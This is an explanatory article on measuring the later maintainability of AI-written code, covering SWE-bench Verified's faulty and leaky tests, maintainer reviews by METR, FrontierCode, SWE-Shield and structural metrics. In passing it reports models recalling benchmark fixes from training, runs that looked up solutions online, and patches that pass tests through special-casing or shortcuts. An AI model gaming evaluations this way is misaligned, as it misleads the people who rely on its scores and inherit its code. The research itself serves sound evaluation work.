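# Grading AI outputs on properties that only show up later

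## Why passing a test at delivery is not enough

AI systems now write software, build spreadsheets, draft reports and propose research ideas. People usually judge this work by outcome-based grading, which means scoring an output by whether its visible result is right at delivery, typically with automated tests. Code passes if it runs and returns the expected values, and a spreadsheet passes if it shows the right total.

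Much of this work then stays in use for years. A company wants a new feature in the program, or an analyst reruns the spreadsheet on next year's figures. Latent quality is how well an output serves these later changes and uses, and grading at delivery does not measure it. Two programs can behave identically at delivery and differ several-fold in how much work they take to change. Most research on this gap concerns code, where tests are explicit and most changes leave a record. Much of it studies coding agents, which are AI systems that read, edit and run code in a repository (a project's collection of files) over many steps.

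### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

For two years, the standard example of outcome-based grading was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The tasks come from SWE-bench, a larger set that Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023. It draws on 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or change request) that the project's developers had already resolved. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the project's files from before the fix, and must produce a patch, which is a set of edits to those files.

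OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how patches are graded. The tests come from the pull request (a proposed change to a code repository, which a maintainer accepts or sends back) in which developers originally fixed the issue. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in, so they check whether the system's patch solves the problem. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has not broken something unrelated. A patch resolves the task only if it passes both groups of tests, which the system never sees.

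One task that the human reviewers approved concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A function crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the hidden test checks that the same input now gives the right expression. A patch that fixed the function in general and a patch that handled that one string as a special case could both pass.

The resolve rate is the share of tasks whose result passes the required tests. In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 33.2% with the best of the open-source agent programs it tried. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent tester, with 97.00%. The next two systems had 96.40% and 96.20%, so first and third place were four tasks apart. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated.

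OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. Many of its tests were faulty, and models had seen the tasks during training. With some prompting, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact human fix for one task, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recalled others in close detail. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but the best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) dates the withdrawal to July 2026 and objects that OpenAI published its findings without task-by-task labels, so nobody outside the company can recompute a score on the sound tasks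 alone.

### Tests err in both directions

Good work can fail a faulty test. OpenAI had tried to remove such tests when it built the Verified set. Three software developers from a group of 93 screened each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. In one task from the original set, a solution could pass the hidden test only if its warning message matched the exact words that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the AI system could not read.

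OpenAI's 2026 audit still found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, which were tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The most common flaw was narrow tests, which require a particular implementation detail. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. Many valid solutions therefore fail before the tests check their behaviour. Other tests were too wide. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the benchmark's task describes only one.

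OpenAI picked the 138 tasks for being hard, so the 59.4% does not carry over to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. OpenAI considered these tasks extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to pass as written. Yet a system that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have remembered them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning, recalled a parameter from a later release of the software. The tests required this parameter, but the issue did not clearly ask for it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can therefore be a reason to trust the result less.

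*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) finds that overspecified tests are more common in harder tasks. Its method flagged them in 13% of the tasks that annotators thought would take a developer under 15 minutes, 25% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 58% of those above an hour. About 72% of the regraded patches on flagged tasks changed verdict. About 32% also changed in a control group, which suggests that some of the changes come from the regrading procedure itself.

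Tests also accept bad work. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the Verified tasks, partly by targeting code that the old tests never ran and partly by inventing plausible wrong patches and writing tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed. The leading agent at the time fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and dropped to fifth place. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor looked for any test that an agent's patch fails and the original human patch passes, and it overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed everything.

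It is less clear how many of these are wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports the results of an earlier audit, PatchDiff, of 877 passing patches from three systems. Running all of the projects' developer tests, instead of the benchmark's selection, showed that 68 of the patches (about 8%) were incorrect. Newly generated tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the human patch on some input. People examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. A difference from the human patch may be a bug, or it may involve a case that the issue didn't specify and the human patch happens to handle one way. The same doubt applies to the 26.8%, which also treats the human patch as the standard. The 8% figure is more reliable, though it is probably too low.

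Better tests can reduce both kinds of error, but they would not measure latent quality, because even a flawless test suite for today's issue doesn't show how hard the next issue will be to fix. Maintainers, who have to deal with the next issue, reject many patches that pass every test.

### Maintainability and technical debt

Software engineers had terms for this long before AI wrote any code. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023), in their quality standard 25010, divide the quality of a product into nine characteristics. Functional suitability, the one that hidden tests mostly check, is the first. Maintainability is another, and it means how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product, whether to correct it, improve it or adapt it to new circumstances. It has five parts:

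- Modularity: a change to one component has little effect on the others.
- Reusability: developers can use the product, or pieces of it, in other systems.
- Analysability: a maintainer can find the cause of a failure, identify the parts that need changing and judge what a change will affect.
- Modifiability: a maintainer can make a change without introducing defects or lowering the existing quality.
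- Testability: somebody can design and run an objective test of whether the product meets a requirement.

A note to the definition allows maintainability to be read either as an inherent property of the product or as the quality that maintainers experience when they work on it. An evaluator can assess the first by inspecting the code, but the second requires watching somebody change it. The draft companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), includes both kinds of measure. For modularity, it counts the modules whose complexity stays under a threshold, which anyone can do without changing the code. For modifiability, it compares the actual time modifications took with the expected time, and it measures the share of modifications that maintainers finished on schedule without causing an incident. The website arc42, which collects practical quality requirements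 for software architects, also follows the second reading. One of its sample requirements is that a team can add a new type of record within five days while changing at most three modules.

Research on AI-written code has only partly followed these priorities. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (*Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, 2025) reviewed 109 papers on qualities other than correctness and held two workshops with people from industry. A third of the papers dealt with security and about 17% with maintainability, but the practitioners put maintainability and readability first. Kadam (*Beyond Passing Tests*, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and found that only 70 measured any quality besides the one the technique was meant to improve. Most of these studies therefore could not show whether, for example, a technique that made code safer also made it harder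 to read.

Poor maintainability often starts as a sensible decision. Technical debt means choices that are convenient now but make later changes harder. The comparison to debt comes from Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on a program for managers of short-term investments. The program often needed massive revisions because new kinds of securities kept appearing. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham wrote. A little debt speeds development as long as the programmers repay it promptly by rewriting the code. Otherwise, every minute they later spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest, and enough of it can bring an engineering organisation to a standstill.

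In Cunningham's account, immature code may run fine and satisfy the customer completely, so it would pass outcome-based grading. It becomes a problem when so much of it accumulates that nobody can master the program any longer.

*Managing Technical Debt*, a later article in *Communications of the ACM*, applies the term beyond first versions and adds that the reasons for taking on debt are not all bad. *Technical Debt*, on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, distinguishes debt that a team takes on deliberately from debt it takes on unknowingly, and prudent debt from reckless debt. A team that takes a shortcut to meet a deadline and writes down what it skipped is in a better position than one that never noticed the shortcut, but hidden tests give both the same grade.

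### Latent quality as an expected value

These ideas fit into one formula:

Q(x) = E[V(x, m, a)]

Here x is the output, such as a program, m is a modification task, meaning a later requested change to x, and a is the successor, the person or agent who makes that change. V is the value of the result when a makes change m to x. E is the expected value, the average of V over all possible changes and successors, weighted by probability. With a finite list of possibilities, this is the sum of p(m, a) × V(x, m, a), where p(m, a) is the probability that successor a is asked to make change m. In the ISO/IEC definition, the "intended maintainers" correspond to a, the corrections, improvements and adaptations correspond to m, and effectiveness and efficiency are two things V can count.

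An outcome-based grade depends only on the output x, while Q also depends on what happens to x in the future. Any method of measuring Q therefore has to choose which future changes to consider, which successor makes them and what counts as success. An expert who reads a patch and calls it hard to maintain also makes these choices when imagining the future work. Two careful studies can make different choices and rank the same programs in opposite orders.

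Suppose two invoicing programs pass the same 20 tests, all in euros. The first program keeps everything about the currency in one place, while the second repeats the euro sign and the rounding rule in each of the nine places where it handles an amount. A customer now wants to send invoices in a second currency as well, which takes one edit in the first program and nine in the second. Suppose also that the successor gets each edit right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that the change works only if every edit is right. The change then works with probability 0.9 in the first program and 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, in the second. If V is 1 for a working change and 0 for a broken one, these probabilities are the two programs' latent quality with respect to this change, even though their grades at delivery were identical.

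The size of the gap depends partly on how capable the successor is. If each edit goes right with probability 0.99, the figures are 99% and 91%, and a study that used such a capable successor might report that structure hardly matters. Structure would matter more if V also counted effort, because the second program still needs nine edits. The gap also depends on the assumption that the edits succeed or fail independently. A successor who understands the rounding rule will probably get it right in all nine places, and one who misunderstands it will get it wrong in all nine. If the edits always succeed or fail together, with a probability of success of 0.9, both programs come out at 90%.

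The choice of changes matters just as much. Suppose only one request in ten concerns currencies, and both programs score 90% on the other nine. The first program then averages 90% over all requests, and the second about 85%.

The tidier program may not have been worth building. Good structure takes time to write, and that time is wasted if the changes it prepares for never come. Suppose, in the same invented example, that keeping the currency in one place takes four extra hours at the start and saves eight hours when the second currency arrives. The extra work saves time on average only if the chance of that request is above one half. At one in ten, the programmer spends four hours for an expected saving of 48 minutes. The formula for Q leaves out the time spent building x, so anyone using it to decide how to build has to subtract that time separately. Q does include some of the waste, because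 a successor has to read past the unused layers to make any other change.

In Cunningham's metaphor, working out a whole program in detail before writing any of it avoids debt but amounts to "payment up-front and in-full". The WyCash team preferred to grow its program from a working prototype, and it revised or rewrote the mature sections many times. That suited a market where large changes were certain but nobody could predict which. If a script's owner runs it once and deletes it, there will be no later version, so a correct result at delivery is nearly all that matters.

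## Expert review of work that passes its tests

When open-source maintainers review a pull request, they check that the code does what the issue asked. They also estimate its latent quality by considering whether it fits the project and whether the next contributor could work on it. Researchers can use this judgement by showing reviewers AI-written patches that already pass the tests and counting how many they consider fit to merge into the project's main version.

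### A first comparison on 18 tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this on a small scale in its *Research Update* (August 2025). It took 18 issues from two open-source projects: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the tests that came with the human fixes.

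On average, 38% of the agent's runs passed all of these tests, with a 95% margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then examined 15 runs, four of which had passed, and judged none fit to merge as it stood. All four passing runs lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code. One got the core function wrong despite passing. The 11 failing runs had these faults at similar rates, except for errors in the core function.

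Some of the faults would cause more trouble later than others. A formatting tool can correct the layout of code in seconds, but if tests are missing, the next person to change the function gets no warning when they break it. A yes-or-no verdict on merging doesn't capture this difference, so METR also estimated repair times. It put the passing runs at 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original maintainers spent on the whole job. METR calls the estimates very rough, since its staff made them by comparing each run with the human fix. The two projects are also stricter about documentation and tests than many teams, so other reviewers might have accepted more of the runs.

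### Blind review by the projects' own maintainers

METR (2026) followed this up in March with a larger study, in which four maintainers reviewed patches to their own projects. Two maintain scikit-learn (machine learning), one maintains Sphinx (documentation) and one maintains pytest (testing). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models wrote these patches: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR did not tell them who or what had written any patch.

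METR asked the reviewers to review as they normally would but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. It also deleted debugging files that the agents had left behind. Both choices favour the AI patches, especially since all four passing runs in the earlier study had missing tests as a fault.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had once merged all of them. On average, they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected patches must have been close to mergeable. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%, which means they accepted its patches half as often as the human ones. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

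Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages can be calculated from these two gaps. If T is the test score and M the raw acceptance rate, then T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2. The agents therefore solved about 58% of the issues according to the tests and about 23% according to the maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing patches are unfit to merge.

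These figures count every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. METR checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found that only one issue had a patch that the tests had wrongly failed.

The 68% baseline is less certain. It is based on only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would remain at either extreme, at roughly 15 points with a 54% baseline and 29 points with an 80% baseline. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too wide. The study doesn't show how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch, because METR divided the scikit-learn patches between its two reviewers.

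The maintainer gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not resolve the issue correctly, some broke other code, and others worked but fell short on quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only the quality rejections concern latent quality. In the rest, the code behaved wrongly in ways that better tests could have caught, so the 24.2 points overstate how much latent quality the benchmark overlooks.

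The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more faults in the core behaviour of its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, patches for many issues that had previously failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains were mostly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

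It is much less certain that the gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error is 5.5. Counting only models that were the best available at their release cuts the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened over time on Sphinx issues but seems to have narrowed on scikit-learn issues. Five models are too few to establish whether it is growing overall.

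METR does not conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and METR warns that later models might perform differently.

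### Turning maintainers' standards into a benchmark

Few maintainers have time to review patches from every new model, so Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards once for a program to apply to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

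The criteria cover six matters:

- whether the patch solves the problem
- whether it breaks anything else
- whether it passes the project's build and style checks
- whether the agent's own tests are meaningful
- whether the patch changes only what it needs to
- whether the code is readable, well designed and in keeping with the project's conventions

Ordinary programs check most of these. For instance, the agent's tests must fail on the old code, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. An AI model reads the patch and grades its readability and design.

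Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning a maintainer wouldn't merge a patch that fails it, or a non-blocker. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero, even if it meets 95% of the criteria by weight. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Some blockers concern design choices that don't affect how the program behaves today. In one task, the agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems. The maintainer requires every line of a long warning to go through this function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the other lines directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear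 on the screen. The blocker matters only for this kind of change, so its importance depends on how likely the change is.

Each task's author checked the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution and by writing an unusual but valid one to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from learning them, so outsiders cannot easily verify that figure.

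In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. The same month, The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 29.3% on the 50 hardest. Cognition then revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version also gives zero to runs that unfairly used the internet, such as by looking up the solution.

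Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score at 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%.

The new version is harder partly for reasons unrelated to maintainability. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines, and it puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs, which is a matter of correct behaviour. It may also be stricter than the projects are. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, and Cognition found that merged solutions often mishandled subtle edge cases. Lu and colleagues gave no score for ordinary human contributors, so FrontierCode has no equivalent of METR's 68%, and a score of 45.5% does not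 mean that a project would accept 45.5% of a model's work.

Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench separates quality from behaviour more cleanly. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports two rates for each model. The basic solve rate counts patches that pass the behavioural tests, and the tasteful solve rate counts those that also meet quality criteria, such as avoiding needless code and following the project's practices. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a basic rate of 62.1% and a tasteful rate of 34.7%. It produced working patches for 59 of the 95 tasks, and 26 of those patches did not meet the quality criteria.

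Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also reached 34.7%. Yet all three models produced tasteful solutions on only 13 tasks, while at least one model did on 55. The models may have different strengths, or one run with one set of grades may be a noisy measure.

### How well AI judges agree with experts

FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench both leave the least mechanical judgements to AI models. Ehrenberg replaced a single judge with a panel of two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and says the panel's grades align with expert annotators' grades, but gives no figure for the agreement.

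*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Shield, a benchmark whose standards come from what maintainers said in past reviews. An AI system read the review discussions of six projects and extracted design constraints, which are rules that limit how a developer may solve a problem. One constraint from Django, a web framework, is that a file-locking function should catch only one specific type of error. An agent's patch caught every operating-system error, which could hide real failures. Human annotators removed vague or irrelevant constraints, leaving 1,787 for 495 issues. Three AI models vote on whether a patch satisfies a constraint, violates it or falls outside its scope.

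On issues from SWE-bench Verified, three agents passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time, but only 33% to 43% of their patches satisfied every applicable constraint. That range understates compliance because it counts patches with no applicable constraint as failures. Without those patches, the share is 43% to 54%. Between 36% and 43% of all patches violated at least one constraint. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to satisfying the constraints. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), never exceeded 0.12.

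These results depend on the accuracy of the AI panel's verdicts. Two experienced developers checked its verdicts on a sample of 318 patches and agreed with 80.8% of them. Yu and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The two numbers are hard to reconcile. If the panel and the developers use three labels in the same proportions, they will agree at least a third of the time by chance, so an agreement of 80.8% gives a kappa of at most (0.808 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or 0.71. The percentage is the safer figure, and it means the developers disagreed with about one verdict in five. Random errors at that rate would make any real link between passing the tests and respecting the constraints look weaker than it is.

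SWE-Shield also partly tests METR's view that better instructions could fix many quality problems. Yu and colleagues showed the agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37% to 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 40% to 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most models passed fewer tests after revising. General requests for quality seem to do even less. Kadam found that, in a single attempt, such requests barely changed AI judges' scores and increased warnings from automatic code analysers. Better models may help more than better prompts, since maintainability rose with capability across the 13 current models in Kadam's comparison.

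AI reviewers also have trouble with plain errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 Django patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Of these patches, 55 were wrong according to the strengthened SWE-ABS tests and a further check of the labels. Each model reviewed the patches at three levels of effort and could run the code and write its own tests. Opus 5.5 at high effort did best but still accepted 45% of the wrong patches, while Haiku 5.5 at low effort accepted 78%.

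Across all nine settings, the models accepted 290 of 495 wrong patches (59%) and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones (9%). Shen and colleagues counted about one in six passing Django patches as wrong. If a reviewer with these average error rates screened such patches, about 11% of those it accepted would be wrong, down from 17% before review. Some of the apparent mistakes may be defensible, because 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong may have failed only on behaviour that the issue didn't specify.

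Kadam's review also mentions that AI judges tend to favour longer answers. Needless length is a fault in code, so this bias could raise the grades of patches that a maintainer would send back. Training a model on such a judge's grades could also make its code longer.

### Review as a forecast

A reviewer who rejects a patch for poor structure is predicting that later changes will be harder. None of these studies followed the patches to find out. METR's 26 minutes of repair, for example, is the estimated time needed to get a patch merged, and the time needed for the next change to the same code could be quite different.

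Maintainers have good grounds for their predictions because they know which parts of a project change often and who usually changes them. An outside evaluator would have to guess. But maintainers' standards assume that humans will do most of the later work. METR says documentation and formatting might matter less once AI agents do most of it, since agents can remember more and type faster. It considers this somewhat unlikely, because good structure seems useful to anyone working on a large project. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare how well agents work on tidy and untidy versions of the same code.

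Reviewers can also approve work that turns out badly. Yu and colleagues describe a Django issue about duplicate database results. An early patch added a call to `distinct()`, passed all the tests and was quickly accepted. Developers later found that it did not handle duplicates correctly with PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, and removed the patch. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three possible solutions and chose a different one. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro also used `distinct()` on the benchmark's version of the issue, and it passed every test.

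## Structural metrics and whether they predict later work

A structural metric is a number that a program computes from code without running it. Computing one takes seconds, while expert review takes hours per patch. Structural metrics measure latent quality only if code that scores well is easier to change later, and much of the research on this comes from companies that sell the metrics. SonarSource sells SonarQube, a static analyser that checks code against a list of rules and reports each violation as an issue. CodeScene sells an analysis tool built around its own metric, CodeHealth.

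### What the metrics count

This Python function adds up the fees on overdue invoices and charges favoured customers less:

```
def late_fees(invoices, today):
    total = 0
    for inv in invoices:
        if inv.due < today:
            if inv.vip:
                total += 5
            else:
                total += 20
    return total
```

Cyclomatic complexity comes from McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, and it treats a program as a graph. Each node is a piece of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one piece to the next. With e edges, n nodes and p separate functions, the complexity is

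v = e − n + 2p

The example has seven nodes (the opening assignment, the loop, the two `if` tests, the two additions and the return) and nine edges, so v = 9 − 7 + 2 = 4. The shortcut in SciTools' *McCabe* is to count the decision points, here the loop and the two `if` tests, and add one. McCabe cared about testing. Length is a poor guide to whether a program can be tested, and McCabe mentions many Fortran programs that were physically small but untestable.

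SonarSource designed cognitive complexity to estimate how hard a program's flow is to understand. Each loop, condition and `else` adds one point, and a nested loop or condition adds another point for each level of nesting. The example scores 7: one for the loop, two for the outer `if`, three for the inner `if` and one for the `else`. If a programmer flattens the function by skipping invoices that are not overdue and choosing between the two fees in a single expression, the cyclomatic complexity stays at 4, but the cognitive complexity drops to 5. When the metric appeared in 2018, hardly any experiments had tested whether it tracks understanding better than older metrics do.

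Halstead volume measures how much there is to read. If a piece of code contains N operators and operands, of which η are distinct, its volume is N × log₂ η. The line `total = total + 20` has five operators and operands (`=`, `+`, `20` and `total` twice), of which four are distinct, so its volume is 5 × 2 = 10.

Duplication is usually the share of lines that belong to a repeated block. Detectors tend to ignore very short fragments, so the invoicing program that repeats its euro sign and rounding rule in nine places could show no duplication.

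The Maintainability Index, which dates from the early 1990s, combines several of these numbers:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

V is the average Halstead volume of the program's functions, G is their average cyclomatic complexity, and L is their average number of lines. Some versions add a term for comments or rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. A higher index should mean more maintainable code, but the index depends mostly on size. Doubling both the length and the volume of the average function lowers it by about 15 points, while adding ten decision points to the average function lowers it by only 2.3. Splitting long functions into short ones therefore raises the index, even if the next programmer has to read as many lines as before.

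CodeScene's tool gives each file a CodeHealth score from 1 to 10, based on the number and severity of its code smells. These are patterns that tend to make code hard to follow, such as deep nesting or functions with too many inputs. A file that scores 9 or more counts as healthy. Borg reports in *CodeHealth as a Prerequisite and Compass for Coding Agents*, a CodeScene research page, that healthy code has on average 15 times fewer defects and that developers add features to it twice as fast. These are associations in existing company code, where the messiest files may also do the most difficult jobs.

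Some structural damage barely affects any of these numbers. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes an agent extending CCMenu, a Mac program that shows the status of software builds. Only some of its server requests need an access token, so the existing code marks the token as optional. The agent's new functions required one. When this caused a compiler error, the agent passed an empty string wherever there was no token. The program then worked, but an empty string now meant "no token", and every call needed the workaround. The proper fix was to make the token optional by adding one question mark to the function's declaration. Doernenburg calls this an anecdote and reports several more like it from the same project.

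### Hidden checks for one property at a time

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses structural checks written for each project instead of general scores. It has 21 small C++ projects, each with a change request that a programmer can satisfy either tidily or with a shortcut. Hidden tests check the behaviour, and a hidden structural check looks for the shortcut. A solution has to pass both.

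In one project, the AI system extends a function called `add` in three steps, from whole numbers to three more types of number. Most systems wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, and the copies passed every test. The structural check requires a single general definition, which would also handle a fifth type if somebody later needed one, whereas the other design would need a fifth copy.

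In another task, a project that can already filter records must also accept filters as a line of text, such as "status=open, priority=3". A tidy solution converts the text into the form the existing filter code accepts, while a shortcut builds a second system for reading and validating values, which somebody must then keep consistent with the original. None of the 23 set-ups that Zhu and colleagues tested passed this task.

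The projects cover nine properties:

| Property | What a good solution does | Projects | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | gives changing data one clear owner | 2 | 59% |
| Change locality | keeps a small change in one place | 3 | 48% |
| Side-effect isolation | keeps logging and similar effects out of core logic | 2 | 48% |
| Testability | avoids hidden dependence on the clock or on chance | 3 | 45% |
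| Extension structure | adds behaviour without special cases | 2 | 41% |
| Reuse | builds on code the project already has | 3 | 32% |
| Interface discipline | keeps interfaces narrow and implementations interchangeable | 2 | 26% |
| Responsibility decomposition | keeps separate jobs in separate components | 2 | 15% |
| Dependency control | lets each module depend only on what it needs | 2 | 4% |

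On average, the set-ups passed 36.2% of the projects. The best two, agents running GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, passed 12 of the 21. The pass rate was 53.5% on projects with a single change and 20.6% on projects with a series of changes, each built on the last.

These rates are a weaker measure of structure than they seem, because a solution that doesn't work also counts as a failure. Of 483 attempts, 175 passed everything, 64 worked but failed the structural check, and 244 failed the behavioural tests or did not compile. About 27% of the working solutions therefore took a shortcut. In both dependency projects, a typical failure was to begin the right redesign but not carry it through the whole project, which broke the code. The agents could read files but could not compile or run anything. With those abilities, which agents normally have, they would have caught many of these errors.

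The structural checks are mostly searches for telltale text, such as a number-parsing command in a file that should not need one. Zhu and colleagues tried each check on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses until it separated them reliably, but an unusual good design could still fail a check. Each set-up also had only one attempt per project. Nobody made the later changes that the shortcuts were supposed to make harder. Four one-line copies of `add`, for example, do no harm unless someone later adds a fifth type of number.

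### AI code can score better than human code

AI-written code sometimes scores better than human-written code on general analysers. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) ran SonarQube on Python solutions to problems from programming websites. People wrote some of the solutions, and GPT-4o wrote the rest, either from the problem alone, with sample solutions in the prompt, or after fine-tuning (extra training) on 240 problems and answers.

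For introductory problems, SonarQube estimated that the issues in human code would take an average of 7.2 minutes to fix, compared with 3.8 minutes for code that GPT-4o wrote from the problem alone. For competition problems, the averages were 7.0 and 6.1 minutes, and the other two AI versions needed slightly longer than the human code. The most severe bugs in human code made up between 71% and 88% of all the bugs SonarQube found, depending on the difficulty level. However, that total pools the bugs from every group, so a group with more code would tend to account for a larger share, and the dataset holds several human solutions per problem.

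Fine-tuned GPT-4o's solutions had the fewest issues overall, but when Molison and colleagues ran 15 solutions from each group, only seven of the fine-tuned model's passed. All 15 human solutions passed, as did 13 written with sample solutions in the prompt and eight written from the problem alone. The analyser measures neither correctness nor completeness, and an empty file would raise no maintainability issues. The 13 passes are unimpressive because the prompts included human solutions to the same problem.

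The human code is also an odd standard for maintainability, because people who write contest solutions want a correct answer quickly and rarely touch the code again. One "critical" issue in the human code was an unused library import, which takes a second to delete.

Research on AI and maintainability has mostly looked at things other than later changes. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (Matias, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 papers published by the end of 2024 and sorted 68 passages about maintainability by attribute. Only five mentioned changeability, or how well software allows a specified modification, while 29 mentioned analysability, which is also part of the ISO/IEC definition of maintainability.

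Those numbers overstate the neglect of changeability. Matias and colleagues filed another 45 passages under evolvability, a system's capacity to keep adapting over the long term, and changeability was the most common attribute there, with 12. They define it the same way under both headings, so its total is 17 of 113 passages, or 15%, compared with 40 for analysability. But only four of the papers dealt with generating code, so the review offers little evidence on how AI-written code holds up when somebody changes it.

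### The same task in clean and messy code

A direct test needs two versions of a program that behave identically and differ only in tidiness. Trivedi and Schmitt of SonarSource built six such pairs for *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). For three of SonarSource's own projects, agents made clean code messy by copying logic, folding helper functions back into the code that used them and adding dead code. For three open-source projects, agents cleaned up messy code by fixing issues that SonarQube had reported. The messy versions had 3.6 to 53 times as many issues as the clean ones, and both versions in each pair passed essentially the same tests.

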